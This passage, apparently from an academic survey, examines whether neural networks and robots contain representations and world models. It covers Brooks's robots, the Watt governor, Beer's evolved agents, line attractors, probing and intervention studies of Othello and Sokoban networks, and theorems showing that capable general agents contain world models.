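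Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued more generally in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994) that some problems are "representation-hungry". One kind involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, such as next week's weather or what would have happened if the bridge had been closed. Nothing in the surroundings can guide behaviour directly in these cases, so something inside the agent has to. The other kind involves properties whose instances share no simple physical feature. Valuable things, for example, include paintings, coins and land. An agent that treats them all alike must have an internal state that groups them, since its senses don't.

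Clark and Toribio thought that the favourite examples of people who reject representation, such as obstacle avoidance, came from outside these two groups. This seems a fair criticism of arguments that generalise from insects to everything else. But even if some internal state must fill the gap, we need a criterion for representation to conclude that the state is one. A sceptic could accept the internal state but refuse to call it a representation. The sceptic would then have to explain what the state does, which is difficult to do without mentioning places in cases like Toto's blocked route.

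Müller instead says that Brooks's robots have exactly as much or as little representation as traditional AI. If a traditional program stores the number 20 in a register, it looks like a representation to us because we can read it, while the settings of Allen's machines don't look like representations. But what the programmers take the number to mean doesn't affect how the program runs. He therefore thinks that both kinds of system are equally free of representation, and that Brooks's distinctive contribution was getting rid of central control.

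He seems right that the two kinds of system should meet the same standard, but it doesn't follow that both fail it. A chess program's stored position affects its moves, whatever anyone calls it, and if the stored position is wrong, the moves will be bad. By the tests of information, use and error, the program represents the board and Toto represents the office.

Müller also cites three practical problems with subsumption from a standard AI textbook. The robots fail when they have to combine sensor readings in complicated ways over time, their tasks are difficult to change, and their designs become hard to understand when many simple machines interact. Commercial robots therefore usually had a reactive layer only at the bottom. Müller still thinks that giving up the picture of a central agent who reads internal descriptions and decides what to do could help AI succeed. He makes an exception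 for conscious agents, which he thinks would need central control.

### Controllers that nobody gave a map

Brooks designed his robots' circuits by hand, so the robots contained a map only if someone put one there. Researchers have since trained neural networks on similar tasks and looked for maps and plans that nobody designed. If the networks contain them, connectionists were right to hope for representations that arise by themselves.

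In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to go to a given location in a building, using only rewards. The robots couldn't see or feel anything and received information only about their own movement and the goal. They used a general-purpose network with a running memory, and nothing in its design favoured maps. In unfamiliar buildings, the robots reached the goal about 95% of the time, using information from roughly their last thousand steps.

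To find out what was in the memory, the researchers took its contents at the end of a trip and gave them to a second agent, which had to travel between the same two points. The second agent took shortcuts that the first hadn't taken. The researchers could also decode a rough map of the building from the memory, though positions that the first agent had visited on a detour were harder to recover than those on the main route.

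This shows that the memory contained spatial information in a form that another agent could use. It doesn't quite show that the first agent steered by a map. Showing that would require moving a wall in its memory and seeing whether it then went around the imaginary wall. Brooks could also reply that a robot that can't see has no way to use the world as its own model, so it is no surprise that it has to remember things. Clark and Toribio would have predicted the same.

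Sokoban is a harder case for Brooks because the whole scene is visible. The player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Kirsh expected purely situation-driven behaviour to fail under this condition. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies a network that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The network is "model-free", which means that it learned from rewards without being given a simulator of the game or a planning procedure.

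They first trained linear probes on the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Together these predictions make up a plan. When the researchers held the player still for five moves at the start of a puzzle, giving the network fifteen rounds of computation, the decoded plan became more accurate. To test whether the network used the plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors for the long route to the activations. The player usually took the long route.

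That is much better evidence than a successful probe alone. It also largely avoids the problem with alignment maps, because the researchers trained the probes to read the plan, not to make the interventions succeed. A square's state can also be wrong, if the player ends up unable to make the push it indicates. However, this network keeps a grid of activations with the same layout as the board, so its designers gave it a convenient place for a plan, though not the plan itself.

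Neither study refutes the claim that central models are unnecessary for behaviour like Allen's. Training may produce a map or a plan even when another solution would have worked. Whether every sufficiently capable agent must have a world model is a question for theorems about agents in general. The Sokoban result does, however, contradict Brooks's view that representations are only in the eye of the observer. Although an observer chose the probes' labels, changing the states they labelled changed where the player went.

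*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) partly explains how a network of the same type plans. Groups of activations hold the planned moves in each direction, and the weights extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. But the network has no unified description of the state of the game, which supports Brooks's distrust of central models fairly well. It handles each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan.

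Bush and colleagues also say that the network's procedure strongly resembles a parallel search from both ends. This claim depends on a theory of computation in a way that the claim about the plan does not. They needed a probe, an intervention and a standard of success to show that a state stands for a future push. But to show that the network carries out a search, someone has to decide how closely its steps must match those of a search algorithm, and whether a procedure that never represents the whole game can count as a search.

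## Explaining networks as dynamical systems

Brooks thought representation was the wrong unit for dividing up an intelligent system, but he had no mathematical theory to put in its place. In the 1990s some cognitive scientists proposed using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time. A dynamical system has a set of possible states and a rule that maps its state at one time to its state at a later time.

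In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defended this as an alternative to the hypothesis that they are computers. But Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) points out that Turing machines and finite-state machines are dynamical systems too, so the definition alone doesn't make the two hypotheses alternatives. His later essay, *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, calls the mathematical idea of a dynamical system, by itself, too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. The more interesting claim is that equations of change explain some systems best, and that describing those systems as computing over representations adds nothing or misleads. Van Gelder's main example is a device from the industrial revolution.

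### The Watt governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load drops or its fire burns hotter. James Watt's governor keeps the speed steady. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing up and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

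In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), van Gelder contrasts this with a governor that an engineer might design by dividing the task into steps. It would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate the necessary change in steam pressure, adjust the valve and start again. Watt's governor has no such steps. The angle $\theta$ of its arms obeys the equation

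$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Here $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n$ the gearing between engine and spindle, $g$ gravity, $l$ the length of the arms and $r$ the friction at the hinges. The first term is the outward push of the rotation, the second is gravity and the third is friction. Van Gelder gives only an outline of a second equation, in which the engine's speed depends on the valve and therefore on $\theta$.

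Suppose that $g/l$ is 20, which corresponds to arms about half a metre long, and that the spindle turns at 5 radians per second (48 turns a minute). The arms settle where the first two terms cancel, which happens when $\cos\theta$ is 20/25, at an angle of about 37°. At 6 radians per second (57 turns a minute), they settle at about 56°. If the speed suddenly jumps from 5 to 6, the arms are still at 37° for a moment, but the first term is now 17.28 and the second is 12, so the arms start to rise. The valve starts to close before they reach 56°, which slows the engine and changes the angle at which they would settle.

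### Does the angle represent the speed?

Van Gelder denies it for four reasons, and Bechtel answers each of them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

Van Gelder first argues that the notion of representation isn't useful here, because ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that the explanations needn't use the word. The flywheel, the arms and the valve work on different physical principles, and the flywheel's speed can't close the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something that could. Anyone who didn't understand the governor would need to be told that the arms' angle registers the speed.

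Van Gelder also argues that correlation isn't enough for representation, and that the angle doesn't correlate with the speed anyway, since it lags behind except at equilibrium. Bechtel agrees that correlation isn't enough, and says a representation also needs a user, another component that employs the state because of the information it carries. He doesn't see the lag as a problem, because a representation can be wrong. When the speed jumps in the example above, for instance, the arms are briefly at the angle for 48 turns a minute while the spindle makes 57.

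Van Gelder argues that the angle of the governor's arms and the speed of the engine continuously determine each other, and that the notion of representation is too simple to describe this relationship. He considers this his deepest objection. Bechtel answers that one thing can stand in for another while the two affect each other. He seems to be right, since a speedometer needle represents a car's speed even though the driver reacts to it and so changes the speed.

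The two define representation in nearly the same way. Van Gelder accepts that a representation is a state that stands in for something and so enables the system to behave appropriately, and the angle fits this definition. But he also requires that treating the state as a representation help explain the system, much as Ramsey does. The angle meets Harding's three conditions but, like a mousetrap's trigger, probably fails Ramsey's test.

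Bechtel's criterion counts many things as representations. He mentions that in fermentation the availability of ADP, a molecule that builds up as a cell uses energy, carries the information that the cell needs more energy. The cell's reactions respond to this information, so yeast would seem to have representations too. Bechtel calls the governor's representation very low-level and doesn't claim that it resembles a concept.

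If he is right, though, the governor may show that a system can represent without computing. Part of the machine uses the governor's arm angle, whereas a thermometer arguably represents only for the person who reads it. But whether the governor computes depends on how one defines computation, as Maley showed in arguing against Piccinini and Bahar.

*Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) argues that such debates rely too much on intuitions about simple devices. It suggests comparing cognition with the MONIAC, an analog computer that modelled a national economy with flowing water. The MONIAC obeys equations of change just as the governor does, but to explain what it was for, we have to say that the water stood for money.

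### Beer's agents

Beer wanted examples that were closer to cognition and still small enough to analyse completely. His simulated agent moves left and right while objects fall towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven distance sensors feed five interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons. Each neuron's state $s_i$ changes according to an equation of roughly this form:

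$$\tau_i\frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(s_j + b_j) + I_i$$

Each neuron's state moves, at a speed set by $\tau_i$, towards the sum of the weighted signals from other neurons and any sensor input $I_i$. The function $\sigma$ keeps each signal between 0 and 1, and $b_j$ is an adjustable offset. Beer set the weights by simulated evolution, keeping agents that ended up close to circles and far from diamonds. The best agent scored 97% on 10,000 random trials.

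This agent first centres the object in its view, then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the scans get smaller until the agent is underneath it. If it is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. Beer explains this with a system of sixteen variables: the states of the fourteen neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. He worked out how the agent would eventually move if the object stayed at each position in its view. But the object keeps moving, so the neurons, like the governor's arms, are always catching up. The discrimination takes place during this lag, as small differences between the two shapes accumulate. If the object stops falling, the agent makes only stereotyped movements that depend on how far away the object is. Beer concludes that the distinction between circles and diamonds arises from the network, the body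 and the falling object together, not from the network alone.

He found no circle or corner detectors among the neurons. The agent's behaviour depends on an object's width, but he found no evidence that any combination of neurons represents that width, and nothing that looked like a decision. He thinks that when the agent mistakenly avoids a circle, its movements have fallen out of step with the object, as when a juggler mistimes a toss, and no state has misrepresented the circle.

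Beer adds that if disturbing a component leads to a particular mistake, this shows at best that the component has a dynamical role. This is a fair objection to experiments that only break something. It is a weaker objection to the swap of *spider* and *ant* described earlier, because the researchers could predict the particular wrong answer from what they took the states to stand for.

*Minimal model explanations of cognition* (Brancazio and Meyer, 2023) defends Beer's models as genuine explanations that can reveal mistaken assumptions about behaviours scientists expected to involve internal representations. This seems the right lesson. The agent shows that one kind of categorising is possible without any obvious representation, but it doesn't show that other systems categorise in the same way. Beer also grants some truth to the objection that his task is too easy because the object never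 leaves the agent's view.

Beer and Paul Williams went on to study a task that requires memory. In this task, which Beer describes in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, two objects fall one after the other, and the agent must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. They gave two explanations of the agent's behaviour.

In dynamical terms, all the agent's states at first move towards a single attractor, a state where they would settle if the input stayed the same. As the second object falls, this attractor is replaced by two, one for catching and one for avoiding. Which attractor the agent approaches depends on the state the first object left it in.

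For the other explanation, they measured the mutual information between each neuron's state and the objects' sizes to find where the agent kept information about the first object after it had gone, and when information about relative size appeared. One neuron carried most of this information while the paths for catching and avoiding were furthest apart. The two methods address different questions, since a path can be traced in one trial but mutual information is defined only across many trials.

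Beer concluded that the two theories are different mathematical lenses, and that it is a mistake to ask which is right. This position is milder than the one he took about circles and diamonds. But mutual information establishes only that a state carries information, so neither theory shows by itself that the agent represents the first object's size.

Beer's work also includes a circuit described both by equations and as a computation. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, when the pairing kept reversing. The simplest successful agent had three neurons. They noted where its state lay after each smell and each reward, extracted a finite-state machine from this, and described the circuit as implementing it. They warned that the machine only summarises the circuit's normal operation.

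### Evidence stored along a line

John Hopfield was analysing networks through their attractors by 1982. Much of the current work on trained recurrent networks follows a method that David Sussillo and Omri Barak published in 2013. Let $F$ be the rule that takes a network's state $h$ to its next state, given an input $x$. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes how researchers search for states that the rule leaves almost unchanged, called fixed points, by making this quantity as small as possible:

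$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h, x) - h\rVert^2$$

They then test what happens to small disturbances near each fixed point. Each direction has an eigenvalue, the number by which a disturbance in that direction is multiplied at every step. According to *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), which applies the test to networks holding a stimulus in memory, disturbances die out if the eigenvalue's size is below 1, grow if it is above 1, and persist if it is about 1. If they persist in one direction and die out in all the others, the fixed points form a line attractor. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (2025) describes such lines as a way of storing graded quantities.

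*Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) trained recurrent networks to watch two channels of pulses and indicate which had more. A network with two units can do a simple version of this. At each step, each unit keeps three quarters of its own value and adds a quarter of the other's:

$$h_1' = 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2, \quad h_2' = 0.25h_1 + 0.75h_2$$

At every step, the difference between the two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, halves while their sum stays the same, so every state with $h_1 = h_2$ is a fixed point. A pulse on the right adds 1 to $h_1$, and a pulse on the left subtracts 1 from it.

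| Pulse | State just after the pulse | State after settling | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| right | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| left | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The sum is always the number of pulses on the right minus the number on the left, and the network answers "right" if the sum is positive. Adding 0.2 to one unit and subtracting 0.2 from the other has no lasting effect. Subtracting 1 from both moves the state along the line, as two more pulses on the left would. Doing this after the three pulses in the table makes the network wrongly answer "left".

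By Harding's conditions, the state's position along the line represents the evidence so far, because it carries information about that evidence, the network uses it to answer, and it can be wrong. The explanation still needs this representation. The analysis of fixed points showed where to look for it and which changes to the state would alter what the network had stored.

The dynamics may also vary less between networks than the weights do. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task differ widely in their weights but share the same arrangement of fixed points. The arrangement can differ, though, in a common task where a network receives two noisy streams of evidence and a cue about which one matters. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) notes that researchers have consistently found two line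 attractors (lines of fixed points) in networks trained on this task, but it presents other solutions in which activity doesn't move along such lines. So researchers have to examine a particular network to learn whether it stores accumulated evidence along a line attractor.

The geometry of the activations doesn't determine what they represent either. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) studies simulated agents that move along a track and stop. Each place on the track corresponds to a place on a curve in activation space. At a constant speed, the position on the curve would indicate elapsed time as well as distance. The researchers therefore tested the agents at half and double the usual speeds, and concluded from where the agents stopped that they were adding up movement, not timing it.

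### Transformers as trajectories

A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step, but each layer of a transformer has its own weights. Researchers can still treat depth as time. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) points out that each layer adds something to the residual stream, $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f(h_\ell)$, which is the form of a standard method for solving a differential equation in small steps. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls the path through the layers vertical, and the path of one layer's state as the model writes successive tokens horizontal. On the vertical path, "attractor" has a looser meaning because the rule changes at every step, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged may not be a fixed point for the next.

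In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at 64 points across its 32 layers for a thousand passages of text. Each coordinate's values correlated strongly from one point to the next, and the vector changed fastest in the last third of the model. When they plotted each coordinate against its rate of change, the curve made about eleven turns on average, but almost none when they shuffled the layers. They also found signs of attractors in the lower layers.

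*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) found that states oscillate during reasoning instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors. The oscillation was the same for every subject and model size, so the paper attributes it to the architecture. If so, we can't use the oscillation to learn what a model represents on a particular task.

Other measurements are more specific. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) fits a separate linear rule for each topic to describe how the model's state moves between layers. *Truth as a Trajectory* uses this movement to classify reasoning as valid or invalid. Like a successful probe, such a classifier doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) found that the movement alone "under-determines the computation", so it also measures the state's position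 at selected layers.

Dynamical systems theory can also help identify what a network represents. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) trained single-layer transformers to predict systems such as oscillators, sometimes from only part of the state. Suppose a model is given only an object's position, which is now 1.2. If the position was 1.0 a moment ago, the next will be about 1.4, but if it was 1.4, the next will be about 1.0. The model has to infer the velocity from past positions. Duthé and colleagues found that attention can reconstruct the missing part of the state in this way, given enough past observations and a large enough hidden state.

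They also found that a single attention head without the usual extra layers can't follow the natural prediction rule here, which is twice the present position minus the previous one. It can't give some past observations positive weight and others negative weight, so it smooths the motion too much. This explanation depends both on the network's equations and on what its states have to keep track of.

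### What the equations leave open

A system can have representations even if the equations that fully predict its behavior have no terms for them, just as the equations for the currents in a laptop have no terms for spreadsheets. Van Gelder himself, writing with Robert Port, allowed that states, attractors and trajectories can represent. They distinguished dynamical systems, whose rules apply to numbers, from computational systems, whose rules apply to whatever does the representing. By that standard, nearly every neural network is dynamical, including those in which researchers have found representations.

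Anthony Chemero puts the challenge better by asking what talk of representation adds once we have the equations. It adds little for the governor beyond explaining why it has arms, but it adds more for the network with two units. The equations predict that subtracting 1 from both units will change the answer. Knowing what the units represent lets us explain why the new answer is wrong, and why networks with quite different weights can do the same thing.

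A dynamical account shows that a system has no representations only if none of the system's states meets the criteria for one. Beer's first agent may have none, but the evidence for that is his search through its neurons, not the fact that differential equations describe it. The network with two units doesn't compute a sum on Piccinini's 2007 account, because its values aren't digits, but it could on his later, generic account. The sum represents the evidence whether or not the network computes it, unless one accepts Coelho Mollo's claim that there is no representation without computation.

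## World models: definitions, theorems and tests

A robot can keep track of where it is in a building without being able to predict where a left turn would take it. Some researchers would call its record of its position a world model. Others reserve the term for the ability to predict what each action would do. Still others use it to mean that a network has recovered the hidden causes of its data. These claims require different evidence and depend on different assumptions about computation, so a network can have a world model under one definition but not another.

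### A simplified world inside the network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require a world model only to record the world's present state. Their example is a network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner by turning a camera image of the living room into motor signals. The network uses a world model if an intermediate state gives the robot's position on a simple floor plan, and that position is enough to determine how the robot moves.

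Let $W$ be the world and $\alpha$ the function that turns it into data, here the camera. We cut the network in two at some layer, so that $f_1$ turns the data into the state of that layer and $f_2$ turns this state into the output. A world model is then a space $M$, such as the positions on the floor plan, together with a function $\varphi_1$ that simplifies the world and a function $g$ that reads the network's state. For every state $w$ of the world, they must satisfy

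$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

We can find the robot's place on the floor plan by looking at the room. We can also photograph the room, run the first half of the network and apply $g$. The equation requires both routes to give the same place, at least approximately.

If $g$ could be any function, we could choose one at random and call whatever it produced a simplification of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require $g$ and $\varphi_1$ to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. The class for $g$ is usually the linear functions, and the class for $\varphi_1$ can include any function that people can readily describe and judge. The limit on $g$ has the same purpose as the limits on alignment maps and raises the same question of what counts as simple for the network.

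Some world models would still be trivial, so the definition includes further conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the data. If a beacon sent the vacuum cleaner its coordinates, finding them in a hidden layer would be unsurprising. Less obviously, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of some geography and social structure, so finding linear geography in a language model doesn't establish that the network learned it. A velocity found in the transformers that predict an oscillator's motion from its past positions wouldn't count as learned either, because it is roughly a linear function of those positions.

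A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function could read it from the output. If the vacuum cleaner's task were to show its position on a phone, its network would have to contain that position, so its model of the position would not be emergent.

The model must also be *causal*, since a network could hold the robot's position and ignore it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed that neuron at 0, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at 1, it wrote positive ones. The neuron doesn't determine the next character, but it does determine the tone. In general, if $h$ picks out some aspect of the output, there must be a function $\varphi_2$ that predicts it from the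 world model:

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

This equation can hold on every ordinary run even if the model has no effect. Suppose a layer stores the robot's position twice, the later layers read only the second copy, and $g$ reads only the first. The first copy then predicts the robot's movements perfectly. To discover that it does nothing, we have to change it without changing the second copy, which puts the layer in a state that no photograph would produce. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore suggest testing the equation on such states.

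Finally, a world model can be *local*, meaning it works only for some inputs. They suspect this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

These conditions require a point at which to split the network, a class of simple functions and a successful intervention, but they don't require the network to follow a particular algorithm. The best-known test case is a network trained on a board game.

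### The Othello network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs at the other end of the board, which may have changed colour several times.

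In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four that are filled at the start. They did not give the network the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and this copy's error rate was 0.02%.

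They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but never below about 25% on the random network.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They had to repeat the adjustment in later layers, because the next layer tended to restore the original colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. For altered boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

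These interventions are good evidence that the network uses something like an internal board. But the probe was powerful enough to compute some of the board state itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this as a reason for caution about the original study.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to say whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). These are the best accuracies across layers that they report for the same network:

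| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With one hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The linear probes for black and white failed because colour depends on two things at once:

| Disc | Whose turn it is | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mine | black's | black |
| mine | white's | white |
| yours | black's | white |
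| yours | white's | black |

This is the same pattern as XOR, and no weighted sum of the first two columns can reproduce it. A probe with a hidden layer can combine them.

The new labels also made the interventions simpler. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations in each layer. This gave 0.10 errors per position, slightly fewer than the earlier method. They also erased discs by pushing a disc's square towards "empty", with 0.02 errors.

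The choice of $g$ determines whether the network counts as representing black and white discs, or only mine and yours. If $g$ has to be linear, the network has a world model in terms of mine and yours but not in terms of black and white. If $g$ may have a hidden layer, the network has both. Nanda and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a network that calculates gravity has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square, which is the quantity that Newton's law uses. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

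That seems too pessimistic about Othello. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. This is a reason to prefer "mine" and "yours" that comes from how the network works, not from the choice of probe, but it relies on a description of which operations the network performs on its own states.

Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, a network's representation of who owns each disc on an Othello board counts as a learned world model, but its representation of which squares are occupied does not. Occupancy is a linear function of the list of moves, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there.

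### Does the network update a board?

Many researchers go further and describe the algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the earlier work as showing that the network first updates its model of the board and then uses the model to predict legal moves. This is a claim about steps and their order, so it isn't enough to show that the board state can be read from the network and has causal effects.

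Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which all 64 squares could be read correctly with the earliest layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves, to see which came first. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the legal moves often came first, and more often towards the end of the game. The trend remained when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares needed to make each legal move possible.

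One explanation is that the network has a shortcut. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so it may be enough to know which squares are empty and a little about what surrounds them. But editing the board state in the activations still changed the predictions in late positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the intervention. The network therefore seems to use both a representation of the board and simpler rules. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that it also relies on brittle heuristics, and treat cases like this as world models that explain only part of a network's behaviour.

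"Updating" the board may also be a misleading description. The network's eight layers are too few to replay a game of up to 60 moves one at a time, as a person would. Nanda and colleagues did find that the network's activations encode which discs each move flips, and that removing this information changes its predictions. They took this as a hint about how the network works out the board, not a full explanation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can recover the board even from a single-layer network, which makes a replay even less likely. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since studied the question in several other language models, using different probing methods.

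Whether the network's states are about a board also depends on more than the states themselves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits the network with an internal model of the game, but connects that model to Othello by "bridge principles". These include the convention that assigns each token to a square and the rule that turns a list of moves into a position. Under a different convention, the same weights could be a model of something else, just as the circuit's inputs could stand for shapes or for lamps.

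### Recovering the hidden causes

Another definition starts from the idea that the board generates the legal moves. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, suppose that hidden variables $z$ produce the data $x$. A network has learned the world model if its representation $\Phi$ recovers those variables up to some simple transformation $T$:

$$\Phi(x) = T(z)$$

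They assume that the data and the hidden variables determine each other. This isn't strictly true of Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

Good performance can't show that a network has recovered the right variables. One can always recode the hidden variables as independent, normally distributed quantities, rotate these, and undo the recoding. The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones and fit the data equally well.

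Zhang and colleagues respond that networks tend to learn simple solutions. They code all data as strings of +1 and −1, and measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of inputs it has to multiply together. In Othello, one number can code whether a disc is "mine" (+1) or "yours" (−1), and another whether it is black's turn (+1) or white's (−1). The disc's colour is then the product of the two numbers, so it has degree 2.

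For a single task, recovering the hidden variables first provably never has a lower total degree than solving the task directly. It can have a lower total degree when many tasks depend on the same variables. Recovering $d$ hidden variables adds at most $d^2$ to the total degree, so it helps if it lowers the degrees of the tasks by more than $d^2$ in total. With three variables, recovery adds at most 9. If knowing them lowers the degree of each task by 2, five tasks are enough.

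This is a plausible explanation of why training on varied tasks might produce world models, but it depends on whether networks minimise this measure. The measure treats multiplying inputs as the basic source of complexity, and Zhang and colleagues find that the result is sensitive to the network's architecture. Their definition also assumes a correct set of hidden variables to recover. That assumption seems harmless for a board game, but it is less clear what the correct variables would be for all the text on the internet.

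### What a capable agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses "world model" to mean the ability to predict the effects of actions. It proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have one, whatever its design.

The environments have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $p$, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities, one for each combination of $s$, $a$ and $s'$.

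An agent is anything that chooses an action when given a goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as eventually getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher in the next step. A goal can also join several sequences with "or", in which case completing any one is enough. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent needn't be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success has to be at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent. This is the regret bound. The theorem states that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can calculate an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each probability $p$, with an error no larger than this:

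$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

For a probability of 0.3 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.02 at depth 1,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left now and then have the door open *at most* $r$ times in ten pushes, or turn right now and then have it open *more than* $r$ times. Its first turn shows which option it is pursuing.

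| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ | Best first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left when $r$ reaches 3. From this we can infer that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, so the error also depends on $\delta$.

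Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The estimates still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

The result doesn't apply to agents that optimise only for the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to succeed, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely success is. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about the size of the probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind. They present their theorem as a reply to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs no models, but it doesn't apply to a robot like Allen, which can't take on arbitrary goals with many steps.

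### Agents that choose at random or can't see

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows what state it is in. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. If the agent may choose at random, $\delta$ must be below one half, because otherwise the agent could answer every bet by tossing a coin and reveal nothing.

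He also shows that simpler bets are enough. We can ask the agent to choose between betting that the door will open on one push and betting that it will stay shut for several pushes in a row. If each push opens the door with probability 0.3, the agent should prefer three failures (probability 0.343) to one opening, but prefer one opening to four failures (0.240). These two choices put the probability of opening between about 0.28 and 0.32.

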